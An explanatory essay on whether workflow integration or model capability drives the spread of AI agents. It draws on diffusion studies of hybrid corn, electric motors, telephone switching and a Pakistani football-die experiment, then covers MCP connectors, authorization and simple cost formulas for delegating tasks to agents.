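# Workflow integration, model capability and the speed at which AI agents spread

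## What does it mean to say that integration sets the speed?

AI agents are artificial intelligence systems that carry out tasks by using software tools, for instance to run code, edit files or operate a website. An agent consists of a model, usually a large language model like those behind chatbots, and ordinary software that feeds the model information and executes the actions it selects. How fast agents spread matters to employers, to security teams and to legislators deciding when a rule should take effect.

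On one view, the speed at which AI agents spread depends more on how well they fit into existing work than on how capable the underlying models are. Agents would then spread fastest when they appear inside programs people already have open, with the access and permissions the work requires. Many forecasts are instead based on the idea that people will give models more work as the models improve. People mean at least three different things when they say that integration sets the speed, and some are more plausible than others.

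### One fault, fixed twice

A programmer might use a chatbot to find out why an online shop charges some customers twice. She opens the chatbot on a separate web page and pastes in the error message, then the file she suspects. The chatbot requests another file, so she finds it and pastes that too. It then proposes a corrected function, which she copies into her code editor and tests. Two tests fail, so she pastes the failures into the chat. Each round takes her a few minutes, and she has to guess which files are relevant. If her employer forbids pasting source code into outside websites, she can't start.

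With an agent inside the editor, she types one sentence describing the fault. The agent searches the project for the payment code, edits it, runs the tests, makes another edit based on the two failures, and shows her the changed lines to accept or reject.

The model could be identical in both cases, but in the editor it has access to files and permission to run tests, and the result lands where she needs it. She would have good reason to use the editor version again tomorrow and perhaps not bother with the chat page. The example doesn't show that the setting matters more than the model, though, because with a model too weak to find the cause, the editor would only have delivered a wrong fix faster.

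### Terms

*Capability* is what a model can do under test conditions, whether or not anyone uses it that way. *Reliability* is how often an agent completes a given kind of task correctly in real use. A model that finds the double-charging fault on one attempt in three is capable of the job, but few programmers would let it work on the payment code unsupervised. In *AI as Normal Technology* (the name of both a 2025 essay and their newsletter), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan call this difference the capability-reliability gap and count it as a major barrier to useful agents. They compare an unreliable agent to a food delivery app that works only 80% of the time. According to Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2026), the two have since co-written a paper proposing that developers measure reliability separately from accuracy because reliability has lagged.

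The *host tool* is the existing program in which an agent appears. In the example it is a code editor, but it can also be a terminal (a window for typed commands), a browser or an office application. *Workflow integration* is the degree to which an agent has the access, permissions, data and place in a routine that it needs to do work where the work already happens. It includes *placement*, which covers the host tool the agent appears in and whether it is on by default. It also depends on *connectors*, software that lets an agent read from or act on another program. If the shop keeps customer complaints in a separate ticketing system, the agent in the editor has no access to them until somebody installs a connector. Developers often build connectors to a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), so that one connector can serve many agents.

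*Adoption* is the share of people or organisations that use agents, and *usage intensity* is how much work those adopters hand over. Adoption can be high while intensity is low. Kapoor and Narayanan cite an August 2024 study of generative AI (chatbots included), in which 40% of US adults had used it but their use came to only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. The same study found faster adoption than for personal computers, which reached 20% of adults within three years. Kapoor and Narayanan object that a computer cost far more to try, and that the comparison ignores hours of use. These figures are too old to be strong evidence about agents now, but the objection about hours applies to any count of users.

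### Invention, innovation and diffusion

The integration claim gets much of its theory from Kapoor and Narayanan's essay "AI as Normal Technology", which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. They call AI "normal" to mean that its effects will depend on what people and institutions do with it, as the effects of electricity and the internet did. They count both of those as normal technologies, so the word does not mean minor.

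*AI as Normal Technology* divides technical change into stages. *Invention* is developing new methods, such as large language models, that improve what AI can do. *Innovation* is developing products that consumers and businesses can use. *Diffusion* is the social process through which use of a technology spreads, and it may require changes to firms, norms and laws. A reviewer for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, applies these stages to law: the next version of a language model is an invention, a better legal research tool running on it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when law firms adopt the tool in large numbers. In slides for a talk of the same title, Narayanan gives the AI code editor as the example of innovation, and splits diffusion into early adoption by individuals and later adaptation by organisations and institutions.

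Each stage has its own speed limit. For invention, Kapoor and Narayanan point to computing costs and to researchers' habit of concentrating on popular ideas, which led the field to neglect neural networks for decades.

Innovation is slower when mistakes do harm. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, could lose millions of games harmlessly and needed only hours. Self-driving cars also improved through repeated practice, but on public roads, and took more than two decades. Booking travel or answering customers is less dangerous than driving, but errors are still serious enough that agents can't learn freely on the job. Organisations also leave much of their knowledge unwritten, so models can't train on it, and privacy concerns stop organisations from sharing much of the rest.

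Diffusion is limited by people, who take time to change their habits, and by organisations, which take longer. Factory owners, for example, needed decades to get the full benefit of electric motors. Caution slows diffusion further where errors are serious. Kapoor and Narayanan give the example of a sepsis prediction tool made by the health-software company Epic. The tool looked accurate in internal validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which revealed the answer during testing but was no help in use.

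If these limits are separate, relaxing one leaves the others in place. A hospital that gets a better model, for example, still has to rewrite its procedures. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that transformative economic effects will take decades even if progress in methods speeds up a great deal.

That conclusion is about the whole economy, which is much broader than the uptake of agents. It could still hold if most programmers were using agents within a couple of years but firms took thirty years to reorganise around them. The essay also describes itself as a statement of a worldview more than the defence of a proposition. It includes the capability-reliability gap among its speed limits, so anyone who cites it to show that models don't matter is misreading it.

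### The position in November 2026

Nineteen months later, models had improved a great deal, but the position had changed less than one might expect. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. They still hold that human and organisational change will limit the pace of social transformation more than progress in capabilities will.

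They show this on a chart with two axes, one for how seriously a person takes AI's potential to transform society and one for how seriously that person takes the bottlenecks between a capability and its effects. They place many AI company heads high on potential and low on bottlenecks. The opposite corner has people who treat existing professions and institutions as fixed, so that technology must adapt to them. The authors place themselves high on both axes, where they think there are few people.

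Kapoor and colleagues use drug development as their main illustration. AI may well speed up the discovery of drugs, but clinical trials take years, so faster discovery alone wouldn't bring cures much sooner. They start from this bottleneck and ask, for example, whether testing could also become faster. For agents, the bottleneck may be a missing permission or a slow review process, which somebody can remove. So if integration does set the pace, the pace can change abruptly when a company decides to change it.

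They also think capability matters. In their view, AI performance on tasks with easily checked answers has pulled far ahead of performance on open-ended ones, and expert reviewers rejected the research papers that frontier agents produced in their first evaluations. If an agent can't do the work reliably, connectors won't fix that. The November essay, a founding statement for a new research group called STABL, offers a thesis about how much people and organisations matter compared with capability. STABL plans to measure such things, but the essay doesn't yet provide a measurement of that comparison.

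### Three versions of the claim

The *strong version* is that capability hardly matters, and that people will use an agent that is in the right place with the right access, more or less whatever model is inside. Few people defend this outright, but some statements come close. In late 2024 Kapoor and Narayanan called the link between capability gains and real-world usefulness extremely weak, and argued that building products on existing capabilities mattered far more at that point than improving those capabilities. A September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, summarises their economic case as the claim that capability improvements won't overcome the barriers to diffusion.

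In the *threshold version*, an agent barely spreads in any setting until it is reliable enough to be worth the trouble. After that, integration sets the pace, and further gains in the model do little to speed adoption. The same September 2025 guide is closer to this version when it describes capability thresholds as necessary but not always sufficient for impact. The threshold version is probably the fairest reading of Kapoor and Narayanan overall.

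The threshold depends partly on how much harm an error does and how easily someone can catch it. Kapoor and Narayanan credit the interfaces of code editors such as Cursor and Windsurf with letting programmers check AI-written code at several levels of detail. Easier checking makes a less reliable agent worth using, so good integration can lower the threshold.

On the *joint version*, capability and integration each raise the value of the other. Access to the payment code, for example, is worth more to an agent that can find the fault. In the simplest form, the speed of spread is proportional to capability multiplied by integration. Doubling either one then doubles the speed, so which matters more depends on how much each has changed. If capability improved tenfold over a period in which integration improved by half, capability would account for most of the acceleration. In another period,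 integration could account for most of it.

### Two comparisons that could tell them apart

One useful comparison keeps the model the same and changes the setting. For example, a company might offer the same model on a chat page and in an editor, or turn it on by default for one group of workers and leave another group to find it. The other comparison keeps the setting the same and changes the model, as when a company puts a newer model into an editor and changes nothing else.

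The strong version implies that uptake should differ a lot between settings and hardly at all between models. The threshold version implies that uptake jumps when a model first becomes reliable enough for a kind of task, and that improvements before or after that point change little. The joint version implies that uptake differs in both comparisons, and that neither integration nor capability is enough alone. In an invented example, of every 100 programmers, 2 use an older model on a chat page and 4 use it in their editor, while 3 use a newer model on the page and 12 use it in the editor. Moving into the editor gains 2 users for the older model and 9 for the newer one. A researcher who tested only the newer model would correctly report that integration quadruples uptake, but would miss that most of this gain depended on having the newer model. To distinguish the joint version from the others,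 a study needs to test at least two models in each of two settings.

Clean comparisons of this kind are rare, partly because users choose their own tools. People who install an agent in a terminal tend to be keener and more skilled than people who open a chat page, so a gap in usage may reflect differences between the users rather than the tools. Randomly assigning users to tools solves this problem when a company allows it.

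A harder problem is that developers improve models and settings together. In May 2026 Google launched the model Gemini 3.5 Flash alongside a new agent application, Antigravity 2.0, and announced that a team of agents had built an operating system for about $900. Kapoor and Narayanan, with three co-authors, pointed out that outsiders couldn't tell how much of the result came from a better model and how much from the effort put into its instructions, which ran to thousands of lines. The run also relied on an elaborate scaffold, the layer of code, prompts and tools around a model that lets it act autonomously. Scaffolds blur the distinction between capability and integration because the same layer can raise an agent's score on a test, which looks like capability, and give it access to a user's files, which is integration. Training also blurs the distinction, since developers now train models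 specifically to use tools.

For almost a year, OpenAI had offered "thinking" models in ChatGPT that work through a problem at length before answering, but according to AI as Normal Technology, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. Their use rose dramatically when GPT-5 came with an automatic switcher that chose the model for the user. Building the choice into the product seems to have mattered, because users had already been able to pick these models from a menu for months. But the switcher arrived with a new model, and slow replies or limits on free accounts may have held down earlier use, so the switcher alone can't be credited with the whole increase.

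## What decided how fast earlier technologies spread?

Agents are only a few years old, so no one can yet follow their spread from the first users to the last. Developers also keep changing models and settings together. Economists and sociologists have traced in detail the spread of seed corn, electric motors and telephone switches, and more recently of a tool that cuts football panels. Their work supports the integration claim, but it also shows that people adopt a technology faster when they gain more from it.

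### Five attributes of an innovation

The sociologist Everett Rogers proposed that five attributes of an innovation determine how fast people adopt it. As TheoryHub's *Diffusion of Innovations* explains, all five are perceptions, so what counts is how the innovation looks to the people deciding whether to use it:

- *Relative advantage* is how much better it seems than whatever it replaces.
- *Compatibility* is how well it fits adopters' values, past experience and needs.
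- *Complexity* is how hard it seems to understand and use.
- *Trialability* is how far people can experiment with it on a small scale.
- *Observability* is how easily other people can see its results.

Complexity slows adoption, and the other four speed it up.

Relative advantage is the closest of the five to capability, because a programmer gains more from an agent that finds the double-charging fault than from one that misses it. The other four are closer to integration. An agent in her usual editor is compatible with how she already works and gives her little to learn. She can try it on one small fault, and her colleagues see the result when they review her changes.

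Relative advantage corresponds only loosely to model capability, because it covers everything that makes the new way better than the old, including price and convenience. An agent that saves a user from copying files into a chat page has more relative advantage than the chat page, even if both use the same model. So a finding that relative advantage predicts adoption doesn't by itself show that capability predicts it.

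*Innovation characteristics and innovation adoption-implementation* (Tornatzky and Klein, 1982) combined the findings of 75 articles to see which attributes of an innovation are associated with its adoption. It listed 30 attributes, including Rogers's five, according to *Innovation adoption attributes* (Kapoor, Dwivedi and Williams). Compatibility, relative advantage and complexity had the most consistent significant relationship with adoption.

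This counts against the strong version of the integration claim, in which capability hardly matters, because relative advantage is on the list. The list doesn't show that integration matters more than capability either, even though it has two attributes for integration and one for capability, because it reflects how consistent each attribute's effect is rather than how large. An attribute that makes a small difference in every study is more consistent than one that makes a huge difference in half of them. *Diffusion of Innovations and the Theory of Planned Behavior in Information Systems* (2014), a later meta-analysis of research on information systems, the field nearest to agents, also reports that every correlation it examined held across studies except the one for complexity.

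Averages over dozens of different innovations can't show what held up any one of them. Case studies are better for that.

### Hybrid corn

Hybrid corn, grown from seed produced by crossing inbred parent plants, yielded about 15 to 20% more than the corn farmers had planted before. In Iowa, hybrids went from 6% of corn acreage in 1935 to 90% in 1940. In Georgia, they reached a tenth of their eventual share only around 1948. Griliches (1957) set out to explain such differences in *Hybrid Corn*.

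He fitted a logistic curve to the record of each area. This is an S-shaped curve, as is the one that the Bass model gives for sales of new products:

P = K / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

Here P is the percentage of corn acreage planted with hybrids at time t, K is the ceiling, a places the curve in time and b sets its steepness. Growth at any moment is proportional to the share already planted and to the distance left to the ceiling. Hybrids go from 12% to 88% of the ceiling in four years when b is 1 and in eight years when b is 0.5. Iowa's b was 1.02, which implies about four years, and Tennessee's was 0.34, which implies nearly twelve.

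The curve separates a late start from a slow spread. The South started late mainly because breeders had to develop hybrids separately for each growing region, and Southern farmers had no satisfactory ones before the mid-1940s. Of the three stages of technical change, the delay was in innovation. Seed companies had gone first to the areas where corn was planted most densely, because they expected the most profit there.

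To explain steepness, Griliches looked at how much farmers stood to gain. The percentage improvement was roughly the same everywhere, so land that already yielded well gained more bushels. An extra 20% is 10 bushels an acre on land that yields 50, but 4 on land that yields 20. Farms with more acres of corn also gained more in total. Depending on the measures and areas he used, these two factors explained 57% to 69% of the variation in steepness. In the best-fitting estimate, hybrid corn spread about 50% faster in areas with twice the earlier yield. An index of living standards added no significant explanatory power.

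Griliches said only that profitability explained the differences "at least in part". He noted in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (1960) that poor land and poor farmers went together so closely that it was very difficult to separate their effects. Selling methods also differed between regions. Salesmen who called on each farmer sold almost 90% of the seed in the Corn Belt, while Southern farmers mostly had to go to a store. Griliches had no data on advertising by seed companies, so his estimates may attribute some of the salesmen's effect to profitability.

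The corn study shows that the size of the gain matters to how fast a technology spreads, but it is only indirect evidence about capability, because the seed's percentage advantage barely varied between areas. The variation was in how much that advantage was worth on a given farm.

Hybrid corn was also easy to adopt. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, note that it required no dramatic changes in farming practice. Farmers could test it on a small plot, and almost none planted their whole acreage with hybrids the first time. Because hybrid corn was easy to try and fit existing practice nearly everywhere, profit was the main remaining factor that could affect how fast it spread.

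### Electric motors

Before electricity, a steam engine or water wheel turned long shafts that hung from the factory ceiling. Belts carried power from the shafts down to the machines, so a broken shaft could stop a whole room. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how the whole network turned from morning to night, however few machines were running.

Factories probably first used electric motors in 1883, but for years most owners just put a motor where the engine had been. In 1895 a motor in the basement of a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, drove 1,200 looms. The mill's owners could install it without changing anything on the factory floor, but they kept most of the old system's faults.

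The larger gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put up lighter single-storey buildings, and alter one section without shutting down the rest. These changes required new factories. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute the slow adoption before the 1920s largely to the old factories still working, which made replacing them unprofitable. Electricity supplied just over 50% of factory power in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929. During that decade, US manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital grew by more than 5% a year, after about three decades of growth below 1% a year.

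The need to redesign old factories explains much of the delay in adopting electricity, but cost and the labour market also affected its timing. In 1891 steam was still cheaper than electricity for factories that used a lot of power, and electricity rates fell substantially in real terms only after 1914–17. David and Wright also attribute part of the 1920s surge to changes in the labour market after mass immigration from Europe ended.

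Electricity already supplied half of factory power in 1919, when the productivity surge began, but most of its effect on output was still to come.

### Complementary investment and the J-curve

*Complementary investment* is the spending on training, reorganisation and other systems that a technology needs before it pays off. Electric motors required new buildings and layouts. Feigenbaum and Gross note that shops adopting barcode scanners in the 1970s also needed inventory software, trained staff and suppliers who would print the labels.

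The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson showed how such spending distorts productivity statistics. Much of it produces things that national accounts miss, such as new procedures and trained staff. Suppose a firm of 100 people produces 100 units a week, then moves 10 people to redesigning its work around a new technology. Output falls to 90 units and measured productivity falls by 10%, although those 10 people are making something valuable. Two years later the redesign is finished, all 100 people are back in production and output reaches 120 units. The statistics now overstate the improvement, because they include the extra output but not the earlier investment that helped to produce it. This pattern is called the *productivity J-curve* because measured productivity dips before it rises.

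A company that adopts agents could therefore see disappointing figures for a while even if the agents eventually pay off. But an early dip is weak evidence either way, because a company that reorganised itself around a useless technology would see one too.

### Telephone switching

AT&T, the dominant US telephone company, was slow to automate despite advantages that should have made automation easy. Feigenbaum and Gross list its capital, sophisticated management, long knowledge of automatic switching and ability to make its own equipment. An inventor had produced a mechanical switch in 1889, but the first dial telephones in AT&T's system did not go into service until November 1919, in Norfolk, Virginia. AT&T replaced its last local operators, on California's Santa Catalina Island, in June 1978.

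In the early decades, AT&T found it hard to replace operators with switches because their work was tied to nearly everything else the company did. Operators made up more than half of the workforce by the 1920s, and AT&T had built its services, prices, accounting, billing and equipment around them. A machine that only connected calls would not have fit the rest of the business. AT&T had to adapt the business to the switches and also modified the switches to suit its needs, so poor fit and immature technology both contributed to the thirty-year wait.

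AT&T then moved much faster, mechanising more than half of the US network between 1920 and 1940, as Feigenbaum and Gross report in *Answering the Call of Automation*. The places still without automatic switching were mostly small. The number of possible connections grows roughly with the square of the number of telephones, from 4,950 pairs among 100 telephones to about 50 million among 10,000. Automatic switching was worth the money because it kept that complexity manageable, and a village exchange had little of it. As with corn, the places with the most to gain adopted the technology first, and small exchanges got it as it improved or as they grew.

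AT&T was a regulated monopoly, so it may have had little reason to cut costs. Feigenbaum and Gross reply that regulation rewarded capital spending, because AT&T could use it to justify higher rates. That is a reasonable answer, but with only one firm, there is no unregulated counterpart to compare it with.

### Footballs in Sialkot

The best evidence that the setting can hold back a good technology comes from an experiment in Sialkot, Pakistan, where manufacturers make 30 million footballs a year. For the experiment, reported in *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues (2017) invented a die, the metal tool workers use to cut panels from sheets of artificial leather, that fitted more pentagons onto each sheet. By a conservative estimate, it reduced total costs by about 1% in an industry where profit margins average 8%.

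Thirty-five randomly chosen firms received the die in May 2012. Fifteen months later, only five of them had used it to make more than 1,000 balls.

When the researchers asked why, owners most often cited resistance from employees. More than 90% of firms paid cutters by the piece. The die slowed cutters down, at least while they were learning to use it, so they would lose pay while the owner got the savings. Some cutters misled owners about the die's value. One large firm that paid its workers a monthly salary plus a bonus bought 40 dies, though it hadn't received a free one.

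Atkin and colleagues then ran a second experiment on the 31 firms from the original group that were still in business. They reminded 16 firms of the die's benefits and offered another demonstration. At the other 15, they gave the same reminder, explained the pay problem to the owner, and offered one cutter and one printer about a month's earnings each for showing the owner that they could use the die. Thirteen firms in each group had not yet adopted it. Within six months, five of the 13 with the bonus offer had adopted the die, and none of the others had. The two bonuses totaled $270, and the die saved the median firm about $413 a month.

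This study is close to the most useful comparison for agents, because the researchers changed the setting while the technology stayed the same. The sample is small, but the result held up in tests suited to small samples. The offer combined a bonus with an explanation, so the bonus may not explain the whole effect, though Atkin and colleagues argue that drawing owners' attention to the die was not enough by itself. J-PAL's *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, a summary of the study, adds that firm size, output quality and the ability of managers and employees were not clearly related to adoption.

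The experiment couldn't show how much a better die would have helped. Owners might well put up with workers' resistance, or change how they pay them, for a tool that cut costs by 20%.

### How well the comparison fits agents

A company needs no new building to use an AI agent, so agents avoid the delay that David and Wright describe in old factories. A programmer can also try an agent on a single bug and stop using it the same afternoon, much as a farmer could try hybrid seed on a small plot. On these grounds, agents should spread more like hybrid corn than like electric motors.

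That works less well once an agent's task touches other people's work. Suppose the online shop wants an agent to refund the customers it charged twice. The shop has to give the agent access to the payment system, decide how large a refund it may issue alone and how the accounts team will check the rest, and settle who is liable for a wrong refund. This is closer to AT&T's problem. Feigenbaum and Gross borrow a distinction between *point solutions*, which fit into an existing task, and *system solutions*, which need a new system around them. An agent that edits code for a programmer to review is nearly a point solution, while one that issues refunds is closer to a system solution, so the same model could spread quickly in one department and slowly in another.

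Pay schemes can hinder the adoption of software, as they did in football making. A law firm that bills by the hour loses revenue if an agent halves the hours, unless it changes its prices. A support worker whose pay depends on the number of complaints she resolves may avoid an agent whose answers take a long time to check. In Sialkot the remedy cost less than one month's savings, which suggests such barriers can be cheap to remove, but most owners there had not removed this one after more than a year.

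Agents also improve as they spread, and a better model can reduce the complementary investment a company needs. For example, if an agent can operate an old booking system through its ordinary screens, nobody has to build a connector. Earlier technologies also improved as they spread. Looking back on his corn research, Griliches discussed hybrid corn's falling price and its rising yields relative to ordinary corn as forces driving its spread. So what looks like slow adjustment to a finished technology may partly have been people waiting for a better or cheaper version.

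### The technologies that dropped out

Studies of diffusion mostly cover technologies that succeeded, which makes quality look less important than it is. Hybrid corn had early failures. Pioneer, the first company devoted to producing hybrid seed, started in 1926 but didn't distribute a hybrid that lasted more than a few years until 1931. Griliches wanted to know how fast farmers accepted good seed, so he sensibly began each area's record when superior hybrids were on sale in commercial quantities. Seed too poor to spread therefore had little chance of affecting his estimates.

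Suppose that 80 of 100 new tools are too unreliable to be worth using anywhere. The other 20 all work well, and those that fit existing routines spread fastest. A historian who studies only those 20 will correctly find that integration explains most of the difference in their speed and quality explains very little, but quality kept the other 80 from spreading. The threshold version of the integration claim predicts both results, and the usual kind of historical study would find only the first.

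Historians study electric motors and automatic switches because those technologies succeeded. Atkin and colleagues deliberately used a die they could show was better, so their experiment didn't test how owners treat bad ones. Weak AI agents are still on the market alongside good ones, so researchers can still record both, as long as they count the agents that people try and abandon as well as those they keep.

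## How does placing an agent inside an existing tool speed up its use?

Putting an agent inside a program people already use can save them effort, because they switch windows less, skip some logins and can try the agent without installing anything. It can also improve the agent's work by giving it files and records that a user might never paste into a chat page. The evidence is stronger for some of these effects than for others.

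### Less switching between programs

The programmer with the double-charging fault kept switching between her editor and the chat page. Each switch takes only a moment, but office workers make a great many. *How Much Time and Energy Do We Waste Toggling Between Applications?* (Murty, Dadlani and Das, 2022) tracked 137 people at three large companies, most of them in jobs such as finance and recruiting. They switched between programs or websites nearly 1,200 times a day and needed a little over two seconds to reorient themselves each time. That adds up to just under four hours a week, or 9% of their working time. Two of the three authors worked for Soroco, which builds the kind of software that took the measurements, so they had an interest in the number being large.

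An agent could remove only some of those switches, and built-in assistants haven't clearly removed any. *Evolving with AI* (2026) compared logs from 400 developers who regularly used an assistant built into JetBrains code editors with logs from 400 who never used it, covering October 2022 to October 2024. The monthly number of returns to the editor from another window grew by about 6.4 each month among users and shrank by about 7.6 among non-users. The assistant may not have caused the difference, since its users were more active in general and may also have been consulting ChatGPT. The assistant mostly completed code and answered questions. An agent that searches the project and runs the tests itself should give a programmer fewer reasons to leave the editor, but these logs are too old to show it.

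People may not notice how often they switch between tools. *AIfred* (2026) tested a desk robot that projects help onto the paper a person is working on. Participants who used ChatGPT on a screen switched between paper and screen 63 times, while those with the robot switched once. Yet both groups rated the disruption as low, at 1.7 out of 5 with ChatGPT and 1.3 with the robot. If people don't notice the reduction in switching, it probably does little to spread a tool. Not having to find and copy the right files is likely to matter more.

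### Files and history

An agent in the editor can read the whole project and its earlier changes, so it can be more reliable than the same model on a chat page, where the user may paste in the wrong file.

*Mind the Metrics* (2025) proposes a code editor assistant for people who build AI software. The assistant would read stored records of a program's past runs, and developers could ask it which errors keep recurring or how to improve a prompt based on the last ten interactions. They could paste ten logs into a chat page instead, but they probably wouldn't do it every day. The paper presents only a design and an illustrated example, so it doesn't show how much better the answers would be.

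### What happens when an agent calls a connector

Suppose the programmer wants the agent to find every complaint about double charges in the shop's ticketing system. Her editor is the *host*. It runs a *client*, which exchanges messages with a *server*, the software that makes the ticketing system's functions available. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the MCP standard that covers such requests, sets out roughly this sequence:

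1. The client requests a list of tools. The server returns, say, one that searches tickets and one that closes them, with a description of each and the inputs it needs. The server can leave out tools that the user has no permission to use.
2. The model picks the search tool and fills in the inputs, such as the phrase "charged twice" and a range of dates.
3. The client sends the call. The server checks the inputs and the permissions, runs the search and returns the tickets.
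4. The host passes the tickets to the model, which can then make another call or go back to the code.

If the model enters a date in the wrong format, the server returns an error that explains the problem, and the model can correct the date and retry. If the server needs something only the user knows, the client gets it from her and sends the call again. The standard recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a call.

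The model acts on the ticketing system only by producing requests, which ordinary software carries out. A connector therefore gives an agent access to the system without improving its judgement, so a weak model can still search for the wrong phrase or close the wrong ticket.

Some connectors already get heavy use. Honeycomb, which sells software for monitoring other software, reported that agents now make nearly 20% of its monthly interactive queries. Model Context Protocol (2026) published Honeycomb's statement with the July 2026 version of the standard. The figure is the company's own, and agents could be replacing people's queries, adding to them, or both.

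### Logins and permissions

An agent running on a programmer's computer can often use the files she can already open. A connector to another company's service needs separate authorization, and under the standard method each employee must approve each connector. In Anthropic's *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors*, a customer recalls that new employees used to face a queue of these approvals. In June 2026 the maintainers of Model Context Protocol wrote that the effort keeps most of the data and tools that connectors could reach "switched off".

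A new method uses the single sign-on that many companies already have to give employees access to connectors, which link Claude to other tools, without a consent page. According to documentation from Anthropic, which develops Claude, Claude sends the connector's authorization server a signed statement from the company's login service confirming the employee's identity. The server checks the statement and returns a token that grants access. The connector is ready as soon as an administrator enables it. Atlassian, which makes software for tracking work, is testing this method for its connector in a private beta.

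In a company with 500 employees and eight connectors, this change would replace 4,000 individual approvals with eight decisions by an administrator. Access could then expand from almost nobody to every employee in an afternoon, although nobody would have it if the administrator refused. The maintainers' announcement explains how the change removes the need for individual approvals, but it gives no usage figures from before and after, so it doesn't show how much more people use agents as a result.

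### A nearly free first trial

A programmer can try an agent that is already in the editor by typing one sentence, but not everyone does. JetBrains built its assistant into the editor and offered a free trial, yet the 400 non-users in *Evolving with AI* never used it in two years. The researchers selected them for that reason, so their number doesn't show how common such people are. Experiments that switch an AI feature on by default give a better idea of how much the first step matters.

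Easy trials also attract people who soon leave. Alpay and Alpay (2025), in *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency*, model use at time t as the sum of two parts:

A(t) = N₀e^(−αt) + U(1 − e^(−βt))

The first part is use driven by curiosity, which starts at N₀ and fades at rate α. The second is use by people who find the agent worthwhile, which grows at rate β towards a ceiling U. Suppose 30 people in a company try an agent at launch and 40 will eventually find it useful, with α at 0.5 a week and β at 0.1 a week. Use falls from 30 people to about 17 after three weeks, then climbs towards 40. A manager who checked at three weeks might cancel the agent just before its use began to grow.

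Making an agent easier to try raises N₀, the initial number of users. The ceiling on use depends on how many tasks the agent is worth using for, so having many users in the first week is weak evidence of how much people will eventually use it.

### Checking and undoing

Host tools other than code editors also let users review or reject an agent's work. Figma, which makes design software, described in a statement accompanying the Model Context Protocol release how users bring AI output onto its canvas, where their teams can refine it. Supabase, a database company, plans to have its tools check with the user before running a query that would delete data. That check has to come first because deleted data may be impossible to recover, whereas a designer can throw away a bad draft.

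If a host interrupts the user with a check before every harmless search, it brings back some of the effort that placing the agent inside an existing tool was supposed to save.

### When is a task worth handing over?

Alpay and Alpay combine these considerations in a formula for the net value of giving an agent a task. In simplified notation:

u = Rv − (1 − R)C − T − F

R is the agent's reliability, v is the value of success and C is the cost of failure. T is the time the task takes, including checking, and F is friction, such as switching between programs. All except R are measured in the same unit, such as minutes of the user's time. Handing over the task is worthwhile when u is above zero.

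Placing an agent inside an existing tool can affect every term except v. Fewer switches and logins lower F, access to the right files raises R, a clear display of changes lowers T, and an undo button lowers C.

Take a task with v = 30, C = 40 and T = 6. These numbers are invented.

| Reliability (R) | Friction (F) | Net value (u) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 12 | −2 |
| 0.80 | 2 | +8 |
| 0.95 | 12 | +8.5 |
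| 0.50 | 2 | −13 |

In the first row, success adds 0.8 × 30 = 24 on average and failure subtracts 0.2 × 40 = 8. Subtracting another 6 for time and 12 for friction leaves u at −2, so the user is better off doing the task herself. Moving the agent into her usual program cuts friction to 2 and makes the agent worth using. A more reliable model gives about the same u without the move. An agent that fails half the time isn't worth using even with no friction, because u would be −11.

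Setting u to zero gives the reliability at which the agent breaks even:

R = (C + T + F) / (v + C)

The agent must succeed 83% of the time to be worth using with friction of 12, 69% with friction of 2 and 66% with none. Better integration can therefore make up for lower reliability, but only down to 66%. Higher reliability can also make up for more friction, but only up to 24, because even an agent that never makes a mistake is worth 24 − F here.

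The limits change if placement affects something other than friction. Suppose an undo button reduces the loss per failure from 40 to 10. The agent that succeeds half the time then has a net value of 15 − 5 − 6 − 2 = +2, so it becomes worth using. This is a plausible reason why an unreliable agent would catch on in code editing, where the programmer can reject a bad change, but not in sending refunds.

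Friction also matters more for small tasks, because switching programs takes as long for a small job as for a large one. With T still at 6 and friction at 12, a task must be worth at least 18 to justify using even a perfect agent. Reducing friction to 2 lowers that minimum to 8. Good placement could therefore raise usage intensity by making many small jobs worth handing over.

### A trial without a documented source

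Alpay and Alpay also report a 12-week trial that, if documented, would be strong evidence for the integration claim. The 850 users were randomly assigned to a standalone tool, a partly integrated one or a deeply integrated one. The growth rate β was 0.120 for the standalone tool, 0.182 for partial integration and 0.238 for deep integration. Users switched between programs 8.3 times an hour with the standalone tool and 2.8 times an hour with deep integration.

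But the paper names neither the company nor the product, and it links to no data. It also describes 18 months of use by 1,200 workers at a Fortune 500 company, which it doesn't name either. The abstract refers to "synthetic analyses", and the paper describes its published code as needing no external data. One of the scripts fits its curves to 21 numbers typed into the program. The trial also has an odd statistic, a perfect rank correlation between integration and growth with p below 0.01. The paper fits only one growth rate for each of the three groups, and three numbers fall in the predicted order by chance one time in six.

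Neither dataset should count as field evidence unless its source is identified. The formula doesn't depend on them, since it only adds up costs and benefits.

### Several steps in a row

The formula deals with one task at a time, but an agent often does several steps before anyone looks at the result. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, offer a theory of when that pays. They treat work as an ordered series of steps. A worker can do a step by hand, or give it to AI and check the output. She can also give AI several adjacent steps and check only the last output, which they call a *chain*. If an attempt fails, the AI starts the chain again, so the expected cost in human time is:

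cost of chain = (time to prompt and check the last step) / (product of the steps' success rates)

In one of their examples, AI is good at the first and third steps and bad at the second:

| Step | Time by hand | Time to prompt and check AI | AI success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| Second | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| Third | 8 | 4 | 90% |

Handled separately, the three steps take at least 35.4 units in total, with the first two done by hand and the third with AI. When AI does all three in a chain, it succeeds only about 26% of the time, so it needs nearly four attempts on average. But checking each attempt takes only 4 units, so the total is 15.6. It makes sense to give AI a step it usually fails, because giving that step to a person would break the chain and add another check.

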